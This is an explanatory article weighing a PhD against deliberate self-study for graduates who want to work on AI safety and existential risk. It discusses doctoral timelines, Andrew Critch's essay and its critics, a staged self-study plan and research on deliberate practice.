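# PhD or self-study for people who want to reduce existential risk and make AI safe

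## What a PhD and deliberate self-study each involve

A PhD and independent study are two common ways to prepare for research on existential risk and AI safety. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Much of it is technical research, which companies, universities and non-profits employ people to do.

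A capable graduate in, say, mathematics or computer science who wants to work on existential risk or AI safety but does not yet have the skills can enrol for a PhD or spend the same time learning alone. In the United States, a PhD will probably take five or six years. In 2015 the mathematician Andrew Critch, who often heard friends with such aims call graduate school a waste of time, defended the degree in an essay called *Deliberate Grad School*. He had in mind what could be called a self-directed PhD, in which the student decides what skills, contacts and results to get from the degree and plans the years accordingly.

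### The doctorate

A PhD teaches research largely by having the student do it. The student joins a university department, works under an adviser (a professor who supervises the research) and finishes by writing a thesis, a long piece of original work that a committee of academics must accept. In technical fields, the student usually receives a stipend, a modest income often given in return for teaching or working on a professor's project. This is not the norm in every field. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Vast Racial Differences in the Financing of Doctoral Education* (2026) reports that, across all fields, about a fifth of white recipients and 38.5% of African American recipients of American doctorates in 2025 paid for the degree mainly with their own money.

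80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, estimates that an applicant for a PhD in machine learning (the branch of computing behind modern AI) will probably need a few publications. Its example is one paper as first author at a workshop, which is less selective than a major conference, and one as third author at a major conference. Applicants also need references from academics, and may have to spend a year or two as research assistants to earn them. Official figures for the length of a degree do not include that time. According to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), a report from the US government's statistics agency for science, the number of people starting full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9% between 2024 and 2025, although total doctoral enrolment held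 steady. Departments may have offered fewer places, or fewer people may have accepted them; the count does not separate the two. Either way, even a good applicant cannot be certain of a funded place.

American programmes commonly take students straight from a bachelor's degree and begin with courses. The rules in Stanford University's *Doctor of Philosophy in Computer Science* are a fair example:

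- In the first year the student works with one to three professors in turn and then settles with a permanent adviser.
- By the end of the third year the student finishes the required courses and passes a qualifying examination, which tests depth of knowledge in the area of the planned thesis. Stanford allows two attempts, and a second failure normally means dismissal.
- In the fourth year the student presents a thesis proposal and completes the last of the required teaching.
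- The remaining time goes to the thesis, with an oral examination before the university confers the degree.

Stanford gives the programme's length as six years. Boston University's *PhD in Computer Science* has the same deadline for qualifying examinations and an expected length of up to five years for students who arrive without a graduate degree. Stanford requires almost no specific courses of everyone, so the rules are more flexible than the list may suggest. Funding restricts students more. According to the FAQ on Stanford University's *PhD* pages, first-year students without their own fellowship are supported by a half-time research assistantship, whose cost the department and the host professor split. Once a student has settled with an adviser, the adviser pays, so the student depends on the same person for income and supervision.

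European doctorates tend to be shorter than American ones, largely because students often arrive with a master's degree and start research at once. The University of Oxford's *DPhil in Computer Science* (a DPhil is Oxford's PhD) has an expected length of three to four years. Instead of qualifying exams, Oxford has two reviews, each normally with an interview by two assessors other than the supervisor. Students must apply for and pass the second review within nine terms of admission, after teaching at least two sets of classes, and must submit the thesis within four years. Some European programmes are closer to the American pattern. The German one described in the Max Planck Society's *Program Structure* opens with courses and a qualifying exam. Part of the gap between the continents also disappears when the master's degree is counted, since a one-year master's followed by three and a half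 years at Oxford comes to four and a half years of graduate study.

In the United States, people who received computer science doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients* gives a median of 5.8 years for mathematics and 5.3 for all the mathematical fields together. The figures come from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, NCSES's yearly survey of everyone who receives a research doctorate from an American university.

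| Field (2024 medians) | Years from start of doctoral programme | Years from start of graduate school | Years from bachelor's degree | Age at doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 5.7 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 30.4 |
| Mathematics | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| Applied mathematics | 5.1 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 29.2 |
| Statistics | 5.0 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 29.9 |

NCSES counts time in the programme from entry to a master's degree if the student took that degree in the same field at the same university, or needed it for admission to the doctorate. The second column also includes master's degrees from elsewhere and any gap before the PhD. That is probably why the computer science figure is so much higher there, since 70% of the field's doctorates in 2024 went to people with a master's. NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives medians for computer and information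 sciences of 5.7 years in 2014, 5.8 in 2019 and 5.6 in 2024, and for mathematics and statistics of 5.3 in all three years, so figures for a newer year are unlikely to differ much. All of these figures leave out people who started a PhD and never finished.

Departments have some control over how long a PhD takes. *The 4-Year Ph.D. Is a Design Choice* (Bowman, Eden and Myers, 2026) describes two doctoral programmes at Michigan State University, in kinesiology and in communication, that average about four years. Both write four years of funding into the offer letter, set a milestone for every year, and arrange the requirements so that each builds on the one before. A second-year research project often becomes the starting point for the comprehensive exam, which in turn overlaps with the thesis. More departments may have to try this, because tight budgets make the customary five years of funding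 hard to sustain. A judge in November 2026 threw out a federal proposal to limit international doctoral students to an initial stay of four years, but Bowman and colleagues think the climate still pushes programmes to shorten. (People on temporary visas earned well over half of the computer science doctorates awarded in 2024.) Neither kinesiology nor communication is much like machine learning, and it is unclear how far the schedule would carry over. But a student in any department can choose course projects and exam topics that will later serve the thesis.

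### Deliberate self-study

Deliberate self-study means learning outside a degree by setting specific goals, practising at the edge of one's ability and seeking feedback, rather than just reading about AI in the evenings. Nobody admits, examines or pays the learner, so they have to provide their own structure.

The early steps in technical AI safety are fairly standard. 80,000 Hours suggests learning to program in Python, then calculus and linear algebra with some statistics, then the basics of deep learning, which is the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. It thinks programming and practical machine learning matter more than the mathematics, and that the exercises are the most useful part of a textbook or online course, worked in order with some help when stuck. A common first project is to build a small neural network that recognises handwritten characters.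 80,000 Hours also advises learners to find out how much a given job requires before spending hundreds of hours preparing, since people learn a great deal on the job.

After the basics, many learners replicate papers. They pick a published experiment, rebuild it from the description and check whether they get the same results. Often they do not at first, and finding out why teaches them details missing from the paper. They can then easily start a project of their own by changing one thing in the experiment to investigate a question nobody has answered, and they can show the write-up to researchers or employers. Learners support themselves with savings, a part-time job or a grant, if a funder is willing to back an individual. Self-study more often lasts months than years.

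Doctoral students also do a lot of self-study. When 80,000 Hours wrote its guide, there were probably no university courses on AI safety, so even university students had to learn the subject on their own. Stanford's doctoral students can now count a course on trustworthy machine learning towards their degree, but a student whose adviser works on something else will still have much to learn alone.

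People who favour self-study often call it deliberate practice, as some of Critch's friends did. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who popularised the term, used it more narrowly for effortful training on specific weaknesses with prompt feedback, usually designed by a teacher. The teacher matters because beginners often miss their own mistakes. A beginner in research, for example, may not notice that an experiment could never have answered the question behind it. By Ericsson's definition, someone working through textbooks alone is usually not doing deliberate practice, however hard they work, unless they find someone to review their work and tell them what to fix. A PhD student may come closer if their adviser is attentive, but may be no better off than someone studying at home if the adviser is never free.

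### The jobs each route prepares people for

How much any of this matters depends on the job. A research lead generates and selects research ideas and decides how to respond to results. A research contributor carries out research whose direction others have mostly set. Many research engineers at AI companies are contributors. According to an 80,000 Hours guide, leads in experimental work spend less of their time programming than contributors do, and need a stronger theoretical understanding and better research taste. Research taste is the ability to tell which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before doing the work. Contributors mainly need to be very good programmers. The guide was written before AI agents did much of the routine coding, so its description of contributors is the part most likely to be out of date.

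The organisation thinks the main benefit of a PhD is probably the chance to practise setting and carrying out one's own research agenda, and calls the degree "practically the default" for people who want to be leads. It does not think the degree is necessary, because contributors sometimes become leads, and the two roles have become less distinct at some large companies. For contributor jobs in experimental research, it often prefers other preparation, such as working as a software or machine learning engineer, and self-study can lead to such a job. Theoretical safety research, which consists mostly of mathematics and careful argument about future systems, has fewer jobs. Most of its contributor positions are probably in universities, and PhD students hold many of them. Someone who wants to prove theorems about AI systems therefore has a stronger reason to enrol than someone who wants to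 run experiments on them.

Fellowships now offer a third route between a PhD and self-study. They are funded, months-long programmes in which newcomers do research under a mentor. MATS, which pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, is a well-known example. A fellowship gives people the mentor they lack when studying alone, and lets them try research before committing years to it. They can do one after a period of self-study, or before or during a PhD.

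### How to compare them

A person choosing between a PhD and self-study needs to compare the best version of each that they could realistically get. Critch ends *Deliberate Grad School* by asking readers who have dismissed graduate school to consider the most useful version of it they could reliably make for themselves before choosing. The same test should apply to self-study. Arguments about graduate school tend to compare a good version of one route with a poor version of the other, which is unfair and doesn't help a particular person decide. They might set a student who picks an important problem and has a generous adviser against a dabbler who abandons three online courses, or a brilliant self-taught engineer against a miserable sixth-year student.

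The comparison should be between the PhD and the self-study that a person could realistically do. If their only offer is from a professor whose grant pays for work on an unrelated topic, that is the PhD to consider, not one at Stanford with a famous safety researcher. Self-study likewise has to be judged by the person's circumstances, such as having savings for eight months and never having finished a project without a deadline. The two plans should also cover the same length of time. Hardly anyone studies alone for six years, so the alternative to a six-year PhD is more like one year of self-study followed by five years in whatever job or fellowship that year makes possible.

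The opportunity cost of a route is the value of the best alternative a person gives up by choosing it. Someone with an offer from a good safety team gives up much more by starting a PhD than someone whose alternative is an unrelated office job, even if the office job has a higher salary. Self-study also has an opportunity cost, which may be a PhD place. How much a person loses by waiting also depends on their AI timelines, meaning their probability distribution over when AI will match or exceed people at most work, or at AI research itself. 80,000 Hours points out that students can do useful research during a PhD, and that the first couple of years of almost any career go largely on learning the basics, so not every year of a doctorate should be counted as lost.

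It is harder to know how much a route helps the people who take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 PhD students later lead research projects, compared with 15 of every 100 people who study alone. Suppose also that 30 of those 100 PhD students would have become leads if they had studied alone, because the university admitted people who were already unusually able and determined. Then the degree accounts for 10 of the 25 extra leads, and the other 15 are a selection effect, a difference in results that comes from who enters a route rather than what the route does for them. Nobody can observe the 30 directly, so counts of how many successful researchers have doctorates are weak evidence of how much a PhD helps.

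Selection effects make both routes look more effective than they are. 80,000 Hours reports that exceptionally talented people have moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year, but their talent may explain most of that speed. The same problem arises within university programmes. Eden examined records from the communication programme at Michigan State and found that students who met their second-year objectives on time typically finished in four years, while those who met them a year late typically took longer. The early deadline may have kept students moving, or those who met it may have been quick at everything and would have finished in four years without it. A graduate choosing between a PhD and self-study therefore has to ask of every success story how much the route helped that person, and whether it would help them as much.

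## Andrew Critch's case for a PhD used deliberately

### The view he was answering

Critch summarizes his friends' case for deliberate practice over graduate school in two sentences, without naming them. Other people expressed similar views themselves around that time. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how altruists can do the most good, left a software job at Microsoft in 2013. In *Drawbacks to Formal Education*, he explains why he decided several times in 2013 and 2014 not to return to university.

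Tomasik mostly objects to having less control over what he studies and how fast. A course moves at the instructor's pace and includes material the student may not need. A degree ties a person to one topic for two to seven years, but his opinion about the most important subject to learn had changed roughly every year. He thinks the main reason to attend college is to signal intelligence and diligence, and that he could have learned most of the material at least as easily alone. He had never found that lacking a credential stopped him from doing something. People with PhDs tend to have more intellectual influence, but he attributes this to a selection effect.

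Tomasik also concludes that someone who programs for a year or two and then lives on the savings would get more research time than a student who teaches. A teaching assistant in philosophy at the University of Minnesota earned $15,000 a year plus tuition and health insurance for a nominal 20 hours a week, while a programmer could earn over $100,000 for 40 to 50 hours. The comparison depends heavily on the teaching load, which was about six hours a week for one of Tomasik's friends and 20 to 40 for another. If the programmer keeps $70,000 after tax and lives on $25,000 a year, one year of work pays for almost two years of study, so nearly two-thirds of the whole period is free for research. A student who teaches for 20 hours of a 45-hour week has a little over half of it free, but would have more research time than the programmer if teaching took less than about 16 hours.

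Tomasik was not alone. Critch also posted his essay, *Deliberate Grad School*, on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, where one commenter had been complaining for years about the forum's "anti-academic sentiment". Another commenter quoted an old interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley. Muehlhauser had studied psychology at university but quickly found that he learned "better and faster as an autodidact".

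However, Tomasik's approach is quite different from deliberate practice. He learns best by studying whatever excites him at the moment, and he skips problem sets because he wants the gist of a subject, not the ability to solve its equations. This may be a good way to get a broad view of the world, but it is much less clear that it would teach someone to do research. Tomasik accepts that there is no substitute for joining a group if the aim is to learn exactly what that group does, because much of its knowledge is never written down.

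### What Critch claims

Critch agrees with his friends that graduate school will not make anyone do good. But he claims that a self-driven person can make a PhD a highly productive path, "perhaps more so than many alternatives", by deliberately using it to acquire useful skills and connections. This leaves room for better alternatives, and Critch adds that graduate school is far from being for everyone. He then gives eight pieces of advice on how to make the years productive.

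Much of the advice depends on having free time. Critch recommends a flexible programme, which he thinks is most common in mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science. Biology and chemistry students may have long laboratory work that they can't shorten by being clever. He wants students to use the spare time to accomplish things outside the degree. During his own PhD he helped found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, and he sometimes volunteered for weeks at a time. He says an ordinary job or a startup would never have allowed this. People who had attended CFAR's workshops later created the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, and secured a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for AI safety research.

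Critch also advises students to learn about a very important topic, such as AI safety. Students who can't write a thesis on it can choose a related but more popular topic, make useful contacts there, and study the important one in their spare time. Critch did something like this himself. According to his website, he moved from pure algebraic geometry to algebraic statistics in 2011 because he had become fascinated by machine learning, and his thesis had applications to machine learning and causal inference.

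Other parts of Critch's advice are meant to build social skills. PhD students who teach calculus have to win over a class that isn't particularly interested in them, unlike friends at a practice talk, who already like the speaker. Critch found this practice useful when he had to explain unfamiliar arguments about AI to sceptical audiences. A LessWrong commenter agreed that teaching is a better way than most to learn public speaking, because the teacher has something to communicate and can later measure how much the students understood. Running a seminar for other graduate students gives practice in organising research events. To show why this matters, Critch cites the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, which brought researchers together around an open letter on AI safety and had several graduate students among its organisers.

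A university also gives students people to learn from. Critch regularly went to talks in the cognitive science and neuroscience departments, and later drew on them at CFAR. He suggests watching how several productive researchers work and copying whatever helps. His adviser, Bernd Sturmfels, taught him that he could finish a paper much faster by trading rough drafts quickly with a co-author than by agonising over every revision before sharing it. A habit like this would be hard to learn from published papers, because they don't show how they were written.

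Critch's last piece of advice is to remember that a PhD need not lead to an academic career. Professors run graduate school, so becoming a professor tends to look like the natural next step, and students choose research that will win them a good postdoc (a temporary research job after the PhD). Important topics are often neglected, and a neglected topic may not be fashionable enough to impress the people who hire postdocs. Critch won his first choice of postdoc, then turned it down to become a stock trader and donate what he earned. He later joined MIRI as a researcher. His website gives a slightly different order of events, in which he took leave from the postdoc in September 2013 to expand CFAR and went into trading the following year. He thinks he might have done more valuable work during the PhD if he had decided in advance not to do a typical postdoc.

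### How far his own example supports the claim

Most of the evidence in the essay comes from Critch's own life, and he was an unusual student. His website lists a bachelor's degree completed between 2004 and 2006. He then began a PhD in Toronto, left with a master's degree after two years, and started again at Berkeley, where he finished in 2013. According to a biography on LessWrong, he was offered university positions in mathematics, mathematical biosciences and philosophy. He would probably have done well on many routes. CFAR dates from 2011 and 2012, around his fourth year at Berkeley and sixth year of graduate study, so his example is weak evidence of how much a student can do on the side in the first year or two.

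It is also unclear how much the PhD contributed to CFAR. Critch compares his hours with those of an ordinary job or a startup, but his friends were recommending self-study, and a person studying at home on savings or a grant has even more control over their time. Founding CFAR didn't require a doctorate either, since Julia Galef, another co-founder, dropped out of a PhD (afiodorov, 2017, *Proud PhD Dropout*). The Musk donation is even less directly connected to the PhD, because it came through the work of many other people after they had attended a workshop.

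Critch's example therefore shows that a PhD can leave room for valuable work, but not that it was a better use of those years than his alternatives. His case seems strongest on the benefits of being around other researchers. Someone working alone can find free time and somewhere to practise public speaking, but will struggle to watch ten researchers at work or to write a paper with someone like Sturmfels.

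### Objections from LessWrong

Readers on LessWrong mostly challenged Critch's picture of student life. One said they had never seen anyone in a rigorous programme who had a lot of free time and could pass the qualifying exams without much study. They suspected that his description fitted only "a narrow slice of lucky individuals". Another added that computer science also involves a lot of laboratory work, in large blocks.

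Other commenters' experiences varied enormously:

- A computer science student at Stanford thought that the exams took at most two weeks of study. This student had a fellowship and could work on anything.
- At the University of California, Los Angeles, computer science students once faced two five-hour exams on consecutive days, covering the entire subject. The department later changed the system.
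- A former student at the University of Buffalo described four courses a semester for two years while teaching at least one, followed by exams that took a week or more. Few students there did any research before their third year, and the average computer science PhD took eight years.
- In one statistics department, students had to teach in every semester except those of their first and last years, although the student who reported this had managed to avoid about half of it.

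The reader who had first objected suggested as an explanation that famous universities can afford to keep nearly all their students, while poorer ones use the exams to remove some. If so, Critch's advice works best for people who can get into the most selective departments. Even in a flexible subject, coursework can take up much of the first year. In *My Graduate Career in Math*, Kun (2025) recalls taking five courses a semester in the first year of a mathematics PhD and says that year was the most work.

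Critch made his claim conditional on passing the exams without too much studying. Applicants can find out in advance whether they are likely to meet this condition by asking current students what the exams are like, how many people fail them and how many hours teaching takes. The anecdotes come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show what is typical, but they show that the choice of department makes a big difference.

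Another commenter warned that the test at the end of Critch's essay, which is to imagine one's best possible PhD, invites the planning fallacy. People tend to underestimate how long their own plans will take and how much will go wrong. A student who imagines founding an organisation in their third year may still be retaking an exam then. Critch partly guards against this by asking for the best version a person could "reliably" make. It is safer to look at what a professor's last five students did with their time and expect something similar. But people who plan to study alone are at least as likely to be too optimistic, and they have fewer predecessors to check their plans against.

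Several readers thought the adviser matters more than Critch allows. One said that a student who doesn't find a powerful and wise mentor is "doing it wrong", and recommended students of Nobel laureates as mentors. The former Buffalo student knew professors who used students as cheap programmers and delayed their graduation, and others who cheered students on and put their own names on the papers. Another commenter described an adviser who persuaded a hesitant student to submit a paper to *Science*, which accepted it. Critch says little about this, perhaps because his own relationship with Sturmfels went well. Even a deliberate student will have trouble following most of Critch's advice if their adviser fills every week with grant work.

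### Later guides to a deliberate PhD

Two graduate students have since written similar guides for people who want to do good with their research. One is at MIT and works on catastrophic biological risks, and the other is doing a PhD in AI safety. Both agree with Critch that students should decide what they want from the degree before the university decides for them, and warn strongly against chasing academic prestige.

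The MIT student adds that a PhD can't provide every benefit at once. The guide lists six possible benefits so that readers can decide which they would give up for the others: a specific technical skill, general research ability, a network of researchers, a credential, publications, and having an impact soon. It gives two invented students as examples. Kevin wants to lead organisations and deal with policymakers, so he needs a credential quickly. He should look for a short programme at a well-known university, put little effort into courses and spend his spare time on outside projects. Anita wants to develop medical countermeasures and already has a paper in *Nature*, but she has never worked in a wet laboratory. She should choose a laboratory that will teach her the skills she lacks, even if it takes longer. Critch would steer people away from laboratory sciences because they leave less free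 time, but that would be bad advice for Anita, who needs to learn laboratory work.

Critch presents the PhD as a way to make connections, but the guide adds that three to seven years in a department can also weaken a student's connections with people who work directly on the problem, and leave the student behind on their latest thinking. The MIT student therefore recommends either finishing very quickly or being extremely careful about which academic incentives to follow. A doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley partly disagreed, having found bad incentives in finance and industry as well. In this student's experience, some advisers let people work on almost anything for three to five years, which is more freedom than most jobs allow. The MIT student replied that researchers can also ask an altruistic funder to support their own project, and do a PhD only if they still lack something,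 such as a research agenda or collaborators.

The guide to AI safety PhDs is more about daily work. It tells students to spend at least a day drafting their own research agenda, separate from their supervisor's, and to keep revising it. It recommends having one main project and one side project at a time, and reviewing progress two to four times a year. It also tells students to put real effort into talks and summaries, because few people will otherwise hear about their results. The guide partly supports Critch on teaching, but says one or two courses early in the PhD provide most of the benefit.

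The two authors differ more in where they expect the useful work to happen. Critch's best example, CFAR, was unrelated to his thesis. In the AI safety guide, the thesis is the useful work, so a good supervisor and a good choice of problem matter more than spare time. Neither guide gives much evidence that using a PhD deliberately beats the alternatives. Both authors were still students when they wrote, and the AI safety guide explicitly covers how to do a PhD, not whether to do one.

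### What Critch has written since

Critch came to recommend academia more strongly as AI safety became respectable there. Around 2016, when Stuart Russell was setting up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Critch offered in *Interested in AI Alignment?* to find a supportive adviser for anyone admitted to certain Berkeley programmes. (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want.) He said he could not confidently have made this offer two years earlier, because few tenured professors would then have taken a student who wanted to work on the subject. This helps explain why the 2015 essay has so much about doing important things on the side.

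In *Leveraging Academia*, Critch gives another reason for sending people to graduate school. Suppose a newcomer needs 100 hours of guidance to become productive, and only ten of them have to come from someone already in AI alignment. A specialist with 100 hours to give can then train one person alone, or ten people who get their other 90 hours from researchers in nearby fields. Critch calls this a gross oversimplification, and the numbers are guesses. The argument is also about what is best for the field, and a newcomer who could get all 100 hours from a specialist might still prefer that. Critch also relied on university admissions to decide whom he would help, which raises a question of fairness. *Notes (from a very jr researcher) on alignment training pipeline* raises the concern that such a filter may be credentialist, and so miss able people outside the top universities.

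Critch has also changed what he tells students to work on. In an email published as *Critch on career advice for junior AI x-risk concerned*, he advises them to get into a good graduate school and at first choose work that improves their own understanding of AI safety. They shouldn't worry about contributing yet, and above all shouldn't pretend that their early projects make AI safer. He compares this to an environmentalist who studies the roots of an obscure tree and calls it work on climate change. A commenter objected that people learn research by doing it, and that those who spend years absorbing knowledge can get completely lost when they have to find a new problem. Critch's advice partly allows for this, because he is happy for students to produce research early as long as they judge it by what it teaches them.

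In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored ten areas separately for helpfulness and educational value. He gave agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they decide, 3 out of 10 for helpfulness and 8 for educational value. He gave accountability in machine learning the reverse. Critch says the scores are entirely subjective, but they make his 2015 advice about choosing a high-impact topic more precise, because a good topic for a student's first two years may be a poor one for the rest of their career.

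Critch also sees a place for time outside institutions. *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, a 2018 write-up of conversations with him, recommends that some people save money and take time off to think about AI. A critic objected that studying in isolation would make some people depressed, that others couldn't afford it, and that physicists don't train this way. The write-up's author replied that the time off was for understanding the problem, and that there were probably better ways to learn skills than independent study. The author expected Critch to agree.

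Newcomers now have more choices than Critch's readers had in 2015. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a system outside academia in which young researchers can find training and funding and publish their own work. This weakens Critch's case, because someone who turns down a PhD today may still have colleagues and an income. Writing a thesis on something else and studying AI safety in the evenings has also become harder to justify. *AGI safety career advice* says that the best mentor may well be someone outside alignment, but that a PhD is long enough, and advanced AI close enough, that the mentor should at least be excited about supervising some research relevant to alignment.

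## How deliberate self-study works and how far it reaches

### The case for studying alone

Self-study is most attractive to someone who knows roughly what job they want and can find out what it requires. Someone who wants to run experiments on language models can study programming, linear algebra and deep learning, and skip almost everything else. As Tomasik argued, they can also go at their own pace. A mathematics graduate might revise linear algebra in two evenings and then need two months to get comfortable training neural networks, whereas a university course in either subject takes everyone a term.

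People who study on their own can also start at once. American departments usually take applications in December for the following autumn, so someone who decides in January to do a PhD will wait about 20 months to begin. In that time, someone studying on their own could probably finish the whole plan below and do a fellowship. If they find after three months that they dislike the work, they can still apply for the PhD in December.

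This works only if beginners can tell what their goal requires, and often they can't. Someone learning from tutorials might never find out how much results vary between training runs, and so mistake noise for a discovery. A good syllabus or an hour with someone who does the job protects against gaps like this.

### A plan for empirical AI safety work

Matt Beard, a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, thinks that efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. His plan starts with a couple of dozen hours of reading and podcasts, which most people can fit in at half an hour a day. They then look through job adverts to see which skills employers want, and try out some of those skills in projects lasting a weekend or a few evenings. They also apply for fellowships and jobs early, because they can learn even from a rejection. Beard advises people who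 aren't getting offers to practise deliberately, work on side projects and publish the results. He reports that almost everyone he has advised who found work in the field followed these steps. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many people followed the same steps and found no work.

Beard's plan covers policy and operations as well as research. For someone aiming at an engineering job on a technical safety team, learning and job-hunting together will probably take about a year. The plan below is for a graduate in mathematics, physics or computer science who can already program a little. The reading time comes from Beard, and the replication time comes from *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, a 2019 interview with Carey, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The other hours are rough estimates.

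| Stage | Hours | Check before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about AI risk and the main approaches to it | 25 | Talk for half an hour with someone in the field about the main problems and a few possible solutions |
| Fundamentals of programming and deep learning | 200 | Write and train a small language model without a tutorial, and explain every part |
| Replicating a recent paper | 40–240 | Reproduce the main result, or find out why it doesn't appear |
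| An original project | 160–240 | Give a clear answer to the question, including how it could be wrong |
| Getting feedback and writing up | 40 | Publish a report and code that a stranger can follow |

The total is about 465 to 745 hours, or roughly three to four and a half months of 40-hour weeks. Someone studying 15 hours a week alongside a job would need seven months to a year.

Besides Python and the mathematics, the fundamentals include PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. A good goal is to rebuild GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy does from scratch in a free video. Learners should at some point close the tutorial and write the model again by themselves, because following a video can easily leave them believing they understand code they could not have written. ARENA, a free set of programming exercises for newcomers to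 AI safety, then teaches more specialised techniques.

For the replication, Carey suggests spending a month on a paper from a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. He says a first attempt normally takes one to six weeks of full-time work, and that someone who needs much longer should build up the skills involved before trying to work in the field. Daniel Ziegler, who had already moved to OpenAI, agreed and added that it might also be worth roughly rebuilding several other papers without trying to match their performance. Carey thinks six months of replications is the right choice much more often than six months of mathematics.

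Suppose a paper reports that training a model to write insecure code also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The learner trains a small public model in the same way and gets harmful answers 3% of the time, while the paper reports 20% (both numbers are invented). They might have trained for too few steps, formatted the questions differently or used a stricter definition of harm. They change one of these at a time until they can explain the gap. For an original project, they might then test whether the effect survives when half of the training data is ordinary conversations.

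Before starting the project, the learner should send a few researchers a one-page description of it, without jargon or references. The page should include what the learner expects to find and what result would change their mind. Many researchers won't answer, but the learner might find out from a single reply that the experiment can't settle the question, or that someone did it last year. Beard, who recommends self-study, thinks a half-hour conversation with an expert can provide more direction and unwritten knowledge than a month of studying alone. This suggests that learners should ask for feedback long before they feel ready.

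People who study on their own also need to decide in advance when to stop. Carey suggests that those who can't get an internship, a reasonably good machine learning job or a place on a master's course after about three months of replications should consider that research engineering may not work out for them. He warns against leaving a job unless it would be easy to find another. He also considers it riskier to skip formal study altogether and aim for an unorthodox organisation such as MIRI, although this can work for people who are exceptionally good at mathematics.

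People who run AI safety organisations tend to recommend something more structured than studying alone. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) draws on answers from 38 of them, and the suggestions for building skills that came up repeatedly were all courses or fellowships. Courses run by BlueDot, a non-profit that teaches AI safety, came first, and MATS came third. People often still need some self-study before they can get into a selective fellowship, but these answers suggest treating it as preparation for working with other people.

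### Research on deliberate practice

Much of the enthusiasm for deliberate practice goes back to a study of violinists. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) compared 30 students at a music academy in West Berlin. The best group was ten students whom professors had nominated as possible international soloists. The researchers matched them by age and sex with ten good students from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin. By these estimates, the best group had averaged 7,410 hours by age 18, the good group 5,301 and the music education group 3,420.

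Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice could largely account for differences in performance, even among experts. For practice to work well, they wrote, learners must be trying to improve at a task that suits what they already know, get immediate and informative feedback, and repeat the same or similar tasks. Without adequate feedback, even highly motivated people improve very little.

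In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. Their interviewers did not know which group each violinist belonged to, a precaution that the original paper doesn't mention. The best group had practised for 8,224 hours by the age of 18 and the good group for 9,844, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the least accomplished group had clearly practised less, at 4,558 hours. Macnamara and Maitra also asked how much of the practice a teacher had designed, and found that these hours predicted skill no better than hours of practising alone. This is mildly good news for people without a teacher, although all the violinists had taken lessons for years.

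Evidence from other fields is less encouraging. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants to estimate how much of the variance in performance accumulated practice explains. At 100%, people's hours of practice would predict their performance exactly, and at 0% they would be no help in predicting it. According to the slightly corrected figures in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020), practice explained 24% of the variance in games, 23% in music and 20% in sports, but only 5% in education and 1% in professions.

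The last two figures don't come from researchers, so these discouraging results may not apply to people hoping to build a research career through practice. The education studies mostly compared how much university students studied with their grades. The studies of professions had only 321 participants, who were programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that deliberate practice may be less well defined in these fields, and that some people may have needed less of it because they knew more at the start.

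The figure can also be low even if practice helps everyone a great deal. Hambrick and colleagues describe a student who could remember about seven random digits at first and 79 after more than 200 hours of training. Another person might have needed 100 hours or 1,000 to get as far. In a study of chess players in Buenos Aires, those who became masters reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice.

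Ericsson objected that the meta-analysis was mostly not about deliberate practice. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, complains that it included attending lectures and students studying alone. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, separate deliberate practice, which on their account needs a qualified teacher, from two other kinds:

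- Purposeful practice is individual work aimed at improvement, without a teacher who knows the most effective methods.
- Naive practice is just doing the activity, such as playing tennis with friends or carrying out one's job.

Ericsson and Harwell reanalysed the data, keeping only studies that met their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice and for measuring performance reliably. Practice then explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after adjusting for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had previously used as evidence for deliberate practice. They also show that he sometimes required a teacher to design the practice and sometimes let learners design it themselves.

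Self-study is at best purposeful practice under Ericsson's later definitions. He thought purposeful practice had most of the characteristics of deliberate practice but was probably less effective than study with a skilled teacher. Whether learners can pass the checks in the plan is a better measure of progress than hours studied, because two people who each put in 600 careful hours may end up with very different abilities.

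### Why research is harder to practise than chess

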